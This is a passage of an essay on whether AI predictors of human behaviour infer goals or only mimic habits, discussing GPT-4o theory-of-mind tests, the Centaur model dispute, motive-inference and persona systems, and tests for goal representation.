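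GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a simple model of a rational person who considers desires, beliefs and effort, and less well with versions that left out one or more of these. The test was fairly easy, since the rational person chooses the nearby box 85 percent of the time. But a rule of always choosing the box matched GPT-4o less closely than the full model did, because GPT-4o sometimes predicted the long walk when the man's desires and beliefs justified it.

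Muchovej and colleagues then moved the same problem to a film festival. The containers became screenings that start in 5 or 90 minutes, and the fruits became action and romance films. A model that applied one general theory of behavior would give matching answers in the two settings. The correlation between GPT-4o's answers in the two settings was only 0.48 for predictions of actions, 0.78 for inferences about beliefs, and 0.18 for inferences about desires.

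The researchers compared GPT-4o's predictions with its inferences by applying Bayes' rule to the predictions. Suppose the man believes that the box holds apples and the basket holds oranges. A model predicts that he will walk to the basket with a probability of 0.9 if he dislikes apples and 0.1 if he likes both fruits, and it initially treats the two preferences as equally likely. If he walks to the basket, the model should put the probability that he dislikes apples at 0.9. A model can pass this test even if it is wrong about people, as long as its answers are consistent with each other.

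GPT-4o's inferences often didn't match those its own predictions implied. *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (2025), an earlier paper on the same experiments, reports no positive correlation between the two in the fruit stories. In the film stories, the correlation was 0.57 for desires, 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 for the two together. GPT-4o did better on a looser test, which checked whether the desires and beliefs it inferred would lead it to predict the observed choice of film. They did between 81 and 89 percent of the time, but there were only two films to choose from, and many combinations of desires and beliefs lead to each.

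Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated, which seems too strong given the 0.57 for desires. They expected other language models to behave similarly but tested none, and newer models may be more consistent. An assistant with GPT-4o's weakness could predict what its user will do next and then help with a desire that doesn't fit that prediction.

Consistency wouldn't prove that the inferred goals are right. Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse planner, which always does the opposite of what serves its goal, would pass the test while getting every goal backward.

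### The dispute over Centaur

Centaur is a very large-scale behavioral clone. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues built it by training an existing language model to predict people's choices in 160 psychological experiments. The data contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, all written as text.

For people whose data it hadn't trained on, Centaur had an average error, measured by −log probability, of 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialized models that psychologists had developed for the individual tasks. Centaur's error is equivalent to giving each choice the person made a probability of 64 percent, and the specialized models' error is equivalent to 57 percent. Centaur also beat the specialized models when the researchers changed the story around one task and when they changed the number of options in another.

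One of the tasks distinguishes habit from planning. The player chooses between two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other one, and then looks for treasure. If a spaceship flies to the other planet and the player finds treasure there, a player who acts from habit will choose the same spaceship again because it led to treasure, while a player who plans will choose the other spaceship because it usually flies to that planet. When Centaur played on its own, some of its games resembled habit, some resembled planning and some were a mixture, much like people's games.

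The cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack, quoted in the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, called Centaur "pretty impressive". Others objected to the claim that it captures human thinking. Science (2025) reported complaints that Centaur could remember too many digits and react faster than any human. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) called it a step toward "a unified model of behavior sans cognition".

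If Centaur's predictions depended on what participants were trying to do, changing the instructions should change the predictions. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text contained, but kept the record of each participant's earlier trials. Centaur still predicted participants' real choices better than the specialized models did on all four tasks. When they removed everything except the sequence of choices, it did so on two.

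Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues, such as whether someone tends to repeat a choice or alternate. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu also attribute much of Centaur's advantage over specialized models to patterns in the order of people's choices. Centaur beat the specialized models even when Xie and Zhu gave it no task, but it did worse than those models on some other tasks when they removed the earlier choices.

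The test with changed instructions is weaker than it seems. The participants never received the order to press J, and the record showed them pressing other keys. A forecaster that took the order fully into account would therefore have had good reason to think they were ignoring it. Centaur's predictions also got significantly worse under all three of Liu and Ding's changes, so it was using some information about the task. A fairer test would be to give real people new instructions, such as to lose as many points as possible, and see whether Centaur could predict their first few choices.

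Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, says the critics have done enough to shift the burden of proof but haven't refuted the wider project. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for caution. Other language models that were given information about the spaceship task, but not trained on it, fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, in some cases with no significant difference.

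### Motives that sound right

Some recent systems write out the motives they infer. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) aims to address the inversion problem that Kleinberg and colleagues described. Its system records what someone does on a computer through screenshots. A language model then groups observations from the same day that form a pattern or seem to conflict, and proposes a motive to explain each group. One observation can support several motives. The model then does the same with the motives from different days to find those that recur.

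An earlier system noted that one participant used a timer website as part of his work routine. The new one inferred that his use of productivity tools showed he intended to work, but that he often turned to them only after tasks had piled up.

Nine people rated 174 statements that the two systems had made about them, on a scale from −3 to 3. For depth, the inferred motives averaged 1.17 and the earlier system's descriptions −0.37. For accuracy, the motives averaged 1.30 and the descriptions 1.72. Zhao and colleagues write that the motives were deeper without sacrificing accuracy, because the difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). But a nonsignificant result in such a small study doesn't show that the two were equally accurate, and the best estimate is that the motives were somewhat less accurate.

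In a separate study, 12 people rated 140 actions that an AI agent proposed for their own tasks. On a seven-point scale, actions based on inferred motives averaged 4.60 for addressing the person's underlying needs, versus 3.84 for actions based on the task's context. Both kinds averaged 4.87 for immediate usefulness. For a report on AI and social media, the context-based agent offered to write an outline. The motive-based agent offered to divide the work into small steps with breaks, because the system had inferred that the person switched to social media when the work felt uncertain.

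The ratings show that people found the motives convincing, but false motives can be convincing too. The depth score depended on whether a statement revealed "who I am, not just what I do", so naming any plausible motive could raise it. People also tend to explain their own habits by inner states, as the coffee-drinking study found, and often accept general descriptions as true of themselves. Researchers could measure this effect by including some motives inferred for other people among those each person rates.

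Some of the motives the system inferred were wrong. One woman rejected its inference that she browsed social media and booked personal appointments when she felt pressure at work. The system had observed another participant only during spring break, so its results described her as she was then. It also treated a man's cooking with friends as a threat to his research. The statement made him wonder, "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" He agreed that the two were in tension but not that this was a problem.

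Inferring a false motive can do more harm than recording a false habit. If a system wrongly records that someone uses a certain timer, little else changes. If it wrongly infers that they browse to escape pressure, it may break up their work, hide their social media and interpret later browsing as more evidence of stress. But the system can test the motive against its log before acting. If pressure causes the browsing, the person should browse less on days without deadlines.

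A description of a user can also improve forecasts without being true. In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare what Amazon shoppers chose with the alternatives on the page and infer the beliefs behind each choice. The model then used these beliefs to write seven *personas* for each shopper, which describe different kinds of people who might have behaved that way.

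The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 predict 985 actions by 15 shoppers. It exactly predicted 25.7 percent of them when given the best-scoring inferred persona, and 17.1 percent when given the shopper's real profile, which was based on interviews and questionnaires. With no profile, it exactly predicted 19.1 percent, so the real profiles made its predictions slightly worse.

Chen and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that the inferred personas capture the shoppers better. The inferred personas describe specific episodes, which helps with predicting the next step, while the real profiles summarize general traits. A fair comparison would put both in the same format. The next-action test may also have been too easy for the inferred personas, because they may have included information from the sessions they helped to predict. In a separate test on product categories, the researchers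 built the personas from 70 percent of each person's sessions and kept the rest for testing, but they mention no such split for the next-action test.

The personas were a poor guide to personality. The language model's estimates of a shopper's traits from a single persona were less accurate than assuming that everyone matched the published population average. The model tended to stereotype, for example by treating every careful shopper as an anxious introvert. Combining all seven personas reduced the errors, but the estimates had an average correlation of only about 0.10 with people's questionnaire answers, which could be due to chance.

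### Must a good predictor represent goals?

Defenders of habit prediction can reply that a system that predicts people well enough must represent their goals somewhere. What people do depends on what they want, so goals are a compact way to store information about their behavior. The taxi model could apply what it had learned about drivers' preferences to intersections where it had no data. A neural network trained on enough varied behavior might learn something similar, even if nobody designed it to.

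A system that predicts a user's behavior well may have inferred the user's goals, but it doesn't have to. Christiano's imaginary table of everything a person would do predicts perfectly and contains no goals. Da Pelo and colleagues argue that many different mechanisms can produce the same behavior, so a good fit doesn't show which one a system uses. No real network could store Christiano's table, though, so goal inference becomes a more plausible explanation as a network succeeds in more situations unlike its training data. The best evidence of this kind would be correct predictions after new combinations of changes to what the user values, can do and knows.

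Researchers could also look inside the network for a pattern of activity that corresponds to the user's goal, and then alter it. Suppose they changed the pattern for "café" to the one for "library". If the network then predicted the best way to the library from every junction, including a detour around a closed street, it would be using that pattern as a goal. Finding the pattern without altering it would be weaker evidence, because a network can contain information that its predictions don't depend on.

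Similarity to human brain activity is even weaker evidence that a system has inferred a goal. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity corresponded more closely to human brain activity after it was trained on people's choices. But Da Pelo and colleagues found that models without this training could also be highly similar, and noted that the similarity could arise because the models and the people were dealing with the same tasks.

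Even if a network represents a user's goal, the system may not act on it. Training for prediction favors using the goal only where that improves the forecast. If the smart pantry's network represented the owner's wish to eat fewer Doritos, it could predict more accurately that the owner will buy small bags at the shop and finish large ones at home. But a separate rule determines what the pantry orders. If that rule is to stock whatever the owner will eat, the pantry will keep ordering large bags.

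Existing systems show a similar gap. LongNAP's notes often describe what users prefer, but the assistant built on it carries out the predicted actions. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, coding agents could identify most of the security flaws they had just written.

A tester could tell the pantry that its owner wants to eat fewer Doritos, then compare its forecast with its next order. The pantry may still be right to predict that the owner will open a bag on nine evenings out of ten when one is in reach. But if it also keeps ordering large bags, it isn't acting on the owner's goal, even if its network represents that goal.
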